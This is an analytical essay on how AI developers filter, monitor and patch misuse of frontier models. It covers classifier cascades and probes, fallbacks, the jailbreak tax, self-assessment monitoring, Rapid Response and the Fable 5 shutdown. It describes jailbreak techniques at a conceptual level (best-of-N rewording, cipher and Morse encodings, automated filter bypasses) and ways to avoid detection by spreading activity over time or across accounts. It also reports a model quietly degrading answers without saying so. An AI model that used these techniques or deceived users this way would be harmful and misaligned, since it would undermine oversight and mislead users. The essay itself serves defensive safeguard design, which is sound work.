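Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. On August 7 Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use the model for their work.

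The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter fires, not whether it now misses more misuse. Rewriting the rules and retraining should make the classifier better at telling misuse from legitimate use, which can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't report what share it caught before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser one.

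### Spending computing power on suspicious conversations

The exchange classifier was a large classifier that checked every conversation, which was wasteful because most conversations are obviously harmless. Anthropic's next design was a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. A flag from the first stage leads to another check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set the first threshold low without annoying users.

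The cascade used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing power. A more efficient second-stage classifier alone reduced computing power threefold, so the cascade and other changes reduced it by a little under a factor of two. The small classifier used about 77% of the remaining computing power because it still had to process everything.

#### A probe that reuses the model's own calculations

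Anthropic then replaced that small classifier with something much cheaper. While a model processes text, it calculates a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which the system normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability of harm:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot a+b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's downloadable models, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

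Training the probe is harder than running it. Each example conversation has only one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to judge the conversation while it is still going on, and a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to distrust innocent openings. Anthropic therefore averages the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger the filter, and gives each position $t$ in the conversation a weight based on its averaged score $z_t$:

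$$\text{weight}_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the harmless opening of a harmful conversation has almost no effect on training, while a mistakenly high score in a harmless conversation has a large effect.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers, the probe blocked attacks almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

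#### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, which processes the text separately from the protected model. The system then combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks a conversation when the combined score is above zero. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65 and the conversation is blocked. If the scores are 1 and −2, the combined score is −0.35 and the conversation continues. A strong enough score from either component can override the other. The system refused 0.05% of requests over a month of real traffic, so about one in 110 of the conversations that reached the second stage ended in a refusal.

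The second stage still uses the probe's output because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the external classifier, so it can catch attacks the classifier misses. Anthropic compared how classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts and found that the probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Adding the probe to an external classifier reduced successful attacks substantially, while adding a second external classifier helped only a little. Anthropic measured this on recorded attacks, though, and an attacker who knows about the probe may learn to fool both it and the classifier.

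#### How much better is the new system?

The table compares the four designs. Computing power is relative to the first system, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals that assume testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a steady rate.

| System | Computing power | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts (range) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
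| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is large and easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing power used on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The improvement in security is much less certain, because the rates are based on 13, two, five and one vulnerabilities, and all the ranges overlap. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in the last system's share of the attempts about 15% of the time. The filters also protected different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000 before testing the two later systems. The new designs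 are probably better, since there are good reasons to expect it and every comparison favors them, but these figures don't establish that the last system is nearly four times as secure as the first.

Anthropic advertises the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on that system's January 2025 rate of 0.38%. In the like-for-like comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more requests than either of the two designs before it.

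Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions past the two-stage cascade. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system had no known universal jailbreak when Anthropic described it in January 2026, but one was found later. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports an automated attack on three Claude models and their deployed filter. The attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filter. Thousands of hours of paid testing can therefore show that a filter is hard for most people to break, but not that it will stop a skilled team with the right tools.

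### Refusing or giving weaker help

Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and now falls back to Opus 5 for biology. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the fallback covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). The announcement notes that Opus 4.8 is also highly capable, so a harmless user still gets a useful answer.

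This makes a wide safety margin easier to justify. Suppose the fallback withholds a share $h$ of the harm a misuser would have done and a share $g$ of the benefit a harmless user would have had. Using it does more good than harm if

$$phL>(1-p)\,gb$$

A refusal withholds all of the harm and all of the benefit. If a fallback to a weaker model withholds 80% of the harm and only 40% of the benefit, it is worth using at half the odds of harm that would justify a refusal. When the harm is 20,000 times the benefit, the threshold falls from a 1 in 20,001 chance of harm to 1 in 40,001. A developer that switches from refusals to fallbacks should therefore send more requests to the weaker model than it used to refuse.

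But the 40% is an average, and some users lose more than others. Someone who wants to understand a blood test loses almost nothing when a slightly weaker model answers, but a researcher designing a drug may need the very abilities that the fallback model lacks, and so may lose as much as a misuser would.

How much harm a fallback prevents depends on how much less capable the weaker model is at the requested task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives from Fable 5. That can't be true of everything the filter catches, because Anthropic lists Opus 4.8 among the weaker models that could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 in the June bypass. For such requests, the fallback doesn't hinder a misuser. The capability gap also narrows when the developer upgrades the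 weaker model, as Anthropic did when it moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so developers need to recheck what the fallback withholds after each upgrade.

#### Whether to tell the user

At launch, Fable 5 treated requests for help with training advanced AI models differently, giving worse answers without saying so instead of openly switching models. Understanding AI reports that some critics argued hidden changes would interfere with measuring the model's abilities and with research in the public interest, while others felt they could no longer trust Anthropic's releases. Fortune (2026) quoted one critic who objected to the restriction itself and called the concentration of such abilities "net negative for humanity". Within days, Anthropic replaced the hidden changes with an open fallback to Opus 4.8.

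An open fallback is better than a secretly degraded answer in nearly all cases. Most people who trigger a filter are harmless, and a secretly degraded answer would give them bad advice, which could do harm if the question is about medicine or industrial safety. Secrecy does have some security value, because a misuser may waste weeks on the bad advice. With an open fallback, he knows that his attempt has failed and can change the wording and try again, but the developer can deal with repeated attempts by counting them.

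### When a jailbreak spoils the answer

People who misuse a model may get worse answers even when they get past its filters, because some jailbreaks make the model's task harder. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, under two attacks of the kind that had got past its first filters. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

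If complicated jailbreaks reliably lowered the quality of answers, a filter that forced attackers to use them would limit damage even when it failed to block a request.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the effect its name and a way to measure it. It is difficult to judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so they made models refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

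$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{normal accuracy}-\text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

On this measure, the two attacks on Opus 4 reduced accuracy by about 56% and 34%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack and found losses ranging from almost nothing to 92%. The most direct ways of undoing the refusal training restored nearly all of the accuracy, so the loss came from the attacks and not from the training. The study also showed no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy, so a reliable jailbreak doesn't have to produce bad answers.

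They compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found no sign that larger models were less affected. A year later Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost only 7.7%. The two studies used different models and attacks, and Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined misuser would. The later result is more relevant to a developer of advanced models because Zhu and colleagues tested models much closer to those now in use.

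The average loss in accuracy also matters less than it seems, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. Most of the 28 jailbreaks couldn't get past Anthropic's current filters. The automated attack that got through at least 92% of the time reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and versions that evaded the filter more thoroughly didn't reduce accuracy any further.

Small losses can still add up over a long plan. Anthropic's 2025 paper illustrates this with a simple model in which a misuser needs detailed answers at many steps and has a 60% chance of getting each one. If he needs ten answers and each is independent, he gets all ten 0.6% of the time. But if a jailbreak leaves each answer 98% as likely to be right as before, he is still 82% as likely to get ten correct answers in a row as he would be without it. The calculation also assumes that he can't recognise a bad answer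 and ask again, which is often true of beginners but not true of experts.

Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance more on some kinds of work. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that require more reasoning, and an early test in which the model carried out a longer task showed an average loss of 40%. However, they tested only a few jailbreaks on that task, and they used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones throughout the main study. They advise developers not to count on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe to release without first testing the particular model, jailbreak and task.

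Even a jailbreak that noticeably reduces a model's accuracy can leave a misuser better off than a fallback model would. On all five question sets, Opus 4.6 under the jailbreaks was still more accurate on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 working normally.

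## Detecting misuse and limiting its damage after filters fail

A jailbroken model can still give good answers, so a developer can't rely on poor answers to limit the damage. The developer has to notice the misuse, confirm that it is real, stop the user and fix the vulnerability. If this takes too long, it may have to withdraw the model. The response time includes every step, so writing a patch in an hour helps little if noticing the jailbreak takes three weeks.

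### Noticing what the filters missed

Offline monitoring can compare many conversations, so it can catch attacks that a filter checks only one piece at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Suppose a filter blocks 299 versions and misses the 300th. Nothing in that version alone reveals the mistake, but in the account's stored record it comes right after 299 blocked requests for nearly the same thing.

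Blocked requests help investigators find the ones that got through, because they show which accounts are worth searching. A filter that catches most attempts therefore makes the rest easier to find, while a very weak filter leaves few such clues.

Some misuse triggers no filter because each request is ordinary. Anthropic says state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers may spread their work over several accounts or use credentials stolen from a business customer. An attacker using a bank's stolen credentials looks like a bank employee until somebody compares the attacker's requests with those the bank's staff normally make.

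Monitoring also reveals less to an attacker than a filter does. When a filter visibly blocks a request, the attacker learns immediately that his wording failed, and after enough blocks he can work out roughly what triggers the filter. Monitoring gives him no feedback until the developer acts, but by then he already has the assistant's answer.

#### Asking the model to assess its own conversations

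In June 2026 Anthropic began using a monitoring method called self-assessment, in which the model that held a conversation also judges it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. The model reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether the model refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model's calculations for the conversation are still in memory, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few words. Users don't see the assessments, and a flag doesn't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that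 may involve harmful activity*.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how much misuse both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified.

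Self-assessment can fail because a prompt that gets the model to help with an attack may also get it to assess the conversation as harmless. Business Today reports that Anthropic accepts the system may miss misuse, especially by people who try to get around it.

#### Keeping the conversations

Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage rule with Fable 5 and applied it from June 9, 2026, to all models of that class. The rule affected only business customers with zero data retention, under which Anthropic had checked each prompt and answer and then discarded them. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

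By default, Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, for instance after an automated system flags it, and the system logs each access in a record they can't alter. The system deletes conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. A patient attacker can exploit this limit by spreading a plan evenly over three months of innocent-looking requests, so that Anthropic has only about a third of it on record at any time.

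Many customers in regulated industries found it hard to accept any storage by Anthropic. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes resistance from companies including Microsoft. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the conversations in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's automated systems still search the conversations, but send any flags to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a system meant to monitor conversations without keeping them.

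Until the new arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no storage. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this option to Fable 5.2, which joined the list of restricted models in November 2026. The filters still check these customers' requests, but nobody can search later for what the filters missed. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw the option if customers misuse it.

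### Confirming that the misuse is real

Most flags are false alarms, so somebody has to sort them. Suppose people have ten million conversations a day with an assistant and its filters flag 0.05% of them, the same share that Anthropic's cascade with a probe refused. Reviewers then get 5,000 flags a day. If ten of these are real misuse, reviewers find nothing in 499 of every 500 flags. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 417 hours a day, or full-time work for 52 people.

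Even if a better filter produced half as many flags and still caught all ten cases, reviewers would find nothing in 249 of every 250 reviews. Self-assessment makes the queue much longer, because a 1% false-positive rate means about 100,000 false alarms a day. Nobody could read them all, so the model also has to rate how urgent each one is.

Counting flags by account reduces the work far more. Suppose the ten million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and that harmless conversations set off the filter at random. Over 30 days, an account has 300 conversations and an average of 0.15 false flags. The probability that a harmless account gets at least three is

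$$1-e^{-0.15}\left(1+0.15+\frac{0.15^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.0005$$

About 500 harmless accounts would reach three flags in a month, whereas reviewing every flag would mean reading 150,000. Someone who tries hundreds of versions of a prompt would reach three flags within minutes. The method works only if the developer can connect flags from different days, which is another reason to store at least the flags. It misses anyone whose jailbreak works on the first try or who uses a new account for each attempt.

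False flags aren't random, though. A security engineer may set off a cyber filter several times a day, so she will reach three flags long before most misusers do. The count can't show whether she has permission to test the network she is asking about, but a colleague can find out with a phone call.

That is an advantage of sending flags to the customer, but the customer then needs staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The arrangement also depends on the customer being honest, because a criminal front company would receive the warnings about its own attacks. Anthropic offers the arrangement only to eligible customers, which reduces this risk but doesn't protect against a dishonest manager at a reputable firm.

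Anthropic argues that human reviewers remain useful as automated review improves, because they can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. But reviewers can also misjudge a case that an automated system flagged correctly, as OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account suggests. A developer could test its reviewers by adding staged cases of misuse to the queue and counting how many they catch.

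### Stopping the user

Once reviewers have confirmed misuse, banning the account immediately can allow more harm than waiting, because the misuser learns from the ban that the developer has found him. Suppose he runs five accounts, each of which gets two harmful answers a day, and investigators have found one of them. If they ban it immediately, he becomes more careful and they need ten days to find the other four, which get 80 harmful answers in that time. If they watch quietly for three days and then ban all five together, he gets 30.

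These numbers are invented. Waiting is a bad idea if a single answer could do great harm, or if investigators have no real prospect of finding the other accounts. When they do wait, they should set a deadline, because the search for more accounts could otherwise go on indefinitely.

Stolen accounts need different treatment because a ban would cut off the customer who owns the account, and the thief might move on to another stolen one. The developer can instead cancel the stolen credentials and tell the owner, who can then find out what else the thief has taken.

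An assistant that carries out attacks by itself leaves much less time to detect misuse and limit its damage. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations, and the model did most of the work on its own, as Zhang and colleagues recount.

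Disrupting the campaign limited the damage but came too late to prevent the attempts. Banning an attacker ends his access to the assistant but doesn't remove him from a network he has already entered or recover data he has already copied. The targets have to do that themselves, so the developer needs to warn them as well as close the accounts.

GTG-1002 also shows why one response time can't suit every kind of misuse. A developer may have weeks to find a misuser who has to read instructions, buy materials and learn a technique, but if the model breaks into the network itself, the damage can begin during the same session. Zhang and colleagues cite a September 2026 threat report in which Anthropic found that criminal groups and politically motivated hackers now run similar campaigns, so developers can no longer assume that such attacks come mainly from governments.

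### Closing the gap

When the developer patches the jailbreak itself, it may have only one or two examples to train a filter on. A filter that learns to recognise only those exact prompts won't stop an attacker who rewords them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few examples are enough to block a whole type of jailbreak.

#### How Rapid Response works

The best of Peng and colleagues' five methods begins with a single successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then imitates the jailbreak for many other harmful requests. They call this proliferation, and they made 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak. They then trained an input filter on the imitations, adding harmless conversations so that the filter wouldn't learn to block everything.

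They tested the filter on six types of jailbreak, using both new attacks of the kind it had been given and variants it had not. One type encodes a harmful request. They gave the filter examples that used a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or the numerical codes that computers use for letters. The unseen variant used Morse code. Another type hides the request in a task such as completing a Python script or a table, and its unseen variant used a paragraph instead.

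With one example of each attack type, the filter reduced successful attacks by an average of 99.6% on the types it had seen and 93.6% on the unseen variants, across GPT-4o and two smaller models that anyone can download. Much of the improvement came from proliferation. Without it, 12% of attacks across both groups succeeded after training, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000 attempts.

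In a simpler method, a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to search for. This method also did well against familiar attacks but lost far more of its effectiveness against the variants, probably because a pattern that matches one disguise is of little use against another.

#### What remains after a patch

The difference between a 99.6% and a 93.6% reduction in a jailbreak's success rate matters a great deal if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a jailbreak worked half the time before the patch. Afterwards, a familiar version works 0.2% of the time and a variant 3.2%. In 30 independent tries, the attacker has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once with the familiar version and a 62% chance with the variant. The patch therefore works much better if the developer also limits the number of tries.

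Peng and colleagues also chose the variants in advance, and they warn that attackers who know how the developer responds may design jailbreaks to exploit that response. They assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, which leaves out the work of finding one case among thousands of flags. Their experiment measured how many examples a developer needs, but not how many days it takes to find them.

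There may also be many jailbreaks to fix. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Patching these one at a time could take a developer months. If many of them rely on the same few tricks, blocking a whole type at once has a better chance of keeping up.

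The same article argues that developers need good channels for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues make a similar point. If most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use the same techniques as misusers, their reports let the developer patch a gap before anyone exploits it. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for such reports on the platform HackerOne and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

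#### The cost in refusals

The patches in the experiment hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues adjusted the trained filter's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and the rate rose only slightly on a set of real ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that this is probably partly because they had trained the filter on conversations from the same collection.

How hard a jailbreak is to patch also depends on what kind it is. Very few honest users write in Morse code, so a filter can block it with almost no effect on them. A jailbreak made up of ordinary-looking questions is much harder to patch, because a filter that blocks those questions also blocks honest users who ask them. Anthropic ran into this problem when it patched Fable 5.

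### Withdrawing the model

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. That day it also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied mostly on unnamed sources, the company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

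#### From the report to the shutdown

On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

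An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, but a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without providing details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter putting the models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and many Anthropic employees. By about 10 p.m. every user had lost access.

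Account checks are useful even after the other safeguards have failed, because they let a developer cut off a particular group of users. Without them, the developer may have to shut the model down completely. Anthropic, for example, cut off everyone only because it couldn't check nationality.

#### The patch and the return

According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1.

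The classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time. In the rare cases when the model still provides some information, Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The extra false positives affect programmers doing routine coding and debugging, as one would expect when the technique resembles ordinary defensive work.

The Miami Herald reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic says the center had also tested the old ones and considered both sets extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model. The suspension therefore allowed time for a review as well as a repair, so we can infer little from its length about how fast Anthropic can write a patch.

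#### Was the danger real?

Anthropic cites tests of other models to support its claim that the bypass gave no real uplift. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what normal defenders would ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer such questions. Moussouris doesn't work for Anthropic, but Anthropic showed her the report.

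Officials disagreed. One told Axios that Mythos had set a bar for national security that other models didn't reach. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the bypass as isolated. The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another person worried about the precedent and called the order "a de-facto licensing regime".

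Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which may be able to do more than the few successful prompts showed. But neither Amazon nor the government has publicly shown that the technique unlocked anything only Fable 5 could do. On the public evidence, the danger was probably small. But the officials had to decide within about a day, before Anthropic had finished comparing the models.

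#### When a withdrawal is worth it

Withdrawing a model stops all misuse and all ordinary use, so withdrawal has a Targetedness Ratio of 1, in Anderljung and Hazell's terms. In the earlier example, misuse does a fifth as much harm as ordinary use does good, so withdrawal destroys five units of benefit for each unit of harm it prevents, even if the filter has failed completely. Withdrawal makes sense only if the jailbreak allows much worse harm than usual.

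A short withdrawal can still be reasonable while nobody knows how bad a jailbreak is. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that it is disastrous and would make the harm 20 times as large as the benefit. Otherwise the harm stays at a fifth of the benefit. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if

$$20p+0.2(1-p)>1$$

which is true when $p$ is above about 4%. If tests bring the probability down to 1%, the developer should restore access, even before it has a patch. On these invented figures, a day's suspension for testing is much easier to justify than one that lasts until the filter is fixed.

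Both the benefit lost and the harm prevented are smaller if people can switch to another model. Anthropic's customers, including any attackers among them, still had Opus 4.8.

A developer can also block requests about an entire field until a patch is ready, as Anthropic did with almost all of biology when it launched Fable 5. Doing the same for cybersecurity would have annoyed many programmers but spared everyone who used the model for other work.

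### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was partly about how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic later pointed out that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to act. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

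The draft scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work that could have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
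| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, and its discoverer keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that let an expert hacker work much faster but required weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

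The sum of the scores determines a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The developer can raise the level afterwards but can't lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it. A jailbreak might reveal a severe new flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable. It might exploit something so basic to the model that a patch will take a long time. It might also become more dangerous when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

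If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, since every scanner detects the flaw.

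According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would also be at level 0, the bottom of the scale. Because the bypass caused a worldwide shutdown, that rating alone is unlikely to settle the argument. But the scale makes clear that critics would have to dispute the score for capability gain.

Much therefore depends on that score, and a developer has an incentive to keep it low. The rule against lowering a result doesn't correct a score that was too low to begin with. An outside body could reduce the problem by doing the scoring or repeating the tests.

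A moving baseline can also lead developers to underrate jailbreaks. Suppose three companies' models can all find a certain kind of flaw once someone jailbreaks them, and no other tool can. If each company counts the other two models as available to attackers, each can give its own jailbreak a capability gain of zero, even though attackers would lose the ability if all three companies fixed their models. The baseline should include only what an attacker could still get if the other developers fixed theirs.

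The scale is not yet a settled standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework has nearly the same four axes but scores each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and breadth under severity, and ease of use and ease of discovery under likelihood.

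A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one without safeguards. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak rated 0, but through its usual policies and security ratings. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

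## Testing the layers separately and together

A severity rating describes a known jailbreak. A developer also needs to know how hard the next one will be to find, how much misuse gets past all the layers together, and how long its staff would take to notice it. Developers and outside testers have published much about how hard jailbreaks are to find, but very little about how quickly anyone stops the people who use them.

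### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, attacks the safeguards of leading models before and after their release. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers, based on that work:

| Step | What the developer does | What the step should produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Says what the safeguards must prevent, who the attackers are and what it assumes about them | A claim that a test could prove wrong |
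| 2. Plan the safeguards | Lists every safeguard it intends to use | A description of what each one is for |
| 3. Gather evidence | Attacks the safeguards separately and together, with help from outsiders | Results of red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks |
| 4. Plan to reassess | Decides how it will test again after release | A schedule that allows for new jailbreaks |
| 5. Judge the whole | Combines the evidence and the schedule | A written argument that outsiders can criticise |

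Developers set the requirements first, which makes it harder to choose a standard after seeing which one their model passes. AISI's example turns a usage rule against carrying out cyberattacks with the model into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. This is still too vague to test unless the developer specifies the attackers, because most safeguards stop a careless beginner and none is sure to stop a government. A testable requirement might be that a biology graduate with $1,000 and a month to spare can't get detailed answers to more than two of ten test questions.

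AISI divides safeguards into three groups for the plan. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep people who seek such help from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups effective over time. Filters are system safeguards, bans are access safeguards and patching is maintenance, so a developer that tests only its filters leaves its access and maintenance safeguards untested.

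The evidence AISI lists mostly shows whether an attack gets through. AISI doesn't mean the list to be complete, but a developer that collected only what is on it could reach the fifth step without knowing how long it takes to ban a user. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* as a model for the written argument.

### What the usual measures miss

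In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a researcher whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic says that outsiders find the subject hard to follow. Jailbreaking looks very easy in social media posts and very hard in some company papers, partly because people measure different things.

The simplest measure is the success rate per request, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Testers can calculate it for thousands of requests, but the result depends on what they count as one request. One tester may send a single message, while another lets an automated attacker reword it many times and counts all the versions as one request. The success rate also gives a rude joke the same weight as help with a weapon.

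Testers who look for universal jailbreaks usually report the hours or dollars they needed to find one. Effort is closer to what deters an attacker, but only the first attacker has to make it. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it before the developer patches it, the cost averages $14 per person. The reported effort also depends on the testers' skill and often comes from a single discovery.

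Anthropic compared its Constitutional Classifiers++ designs by vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, a rate that also counts failed attempts. But attempts vary in quality. If testers start using a script to send 100,000 near-copies of a failed prompt, the rate drops even though the filter hasn't improved.

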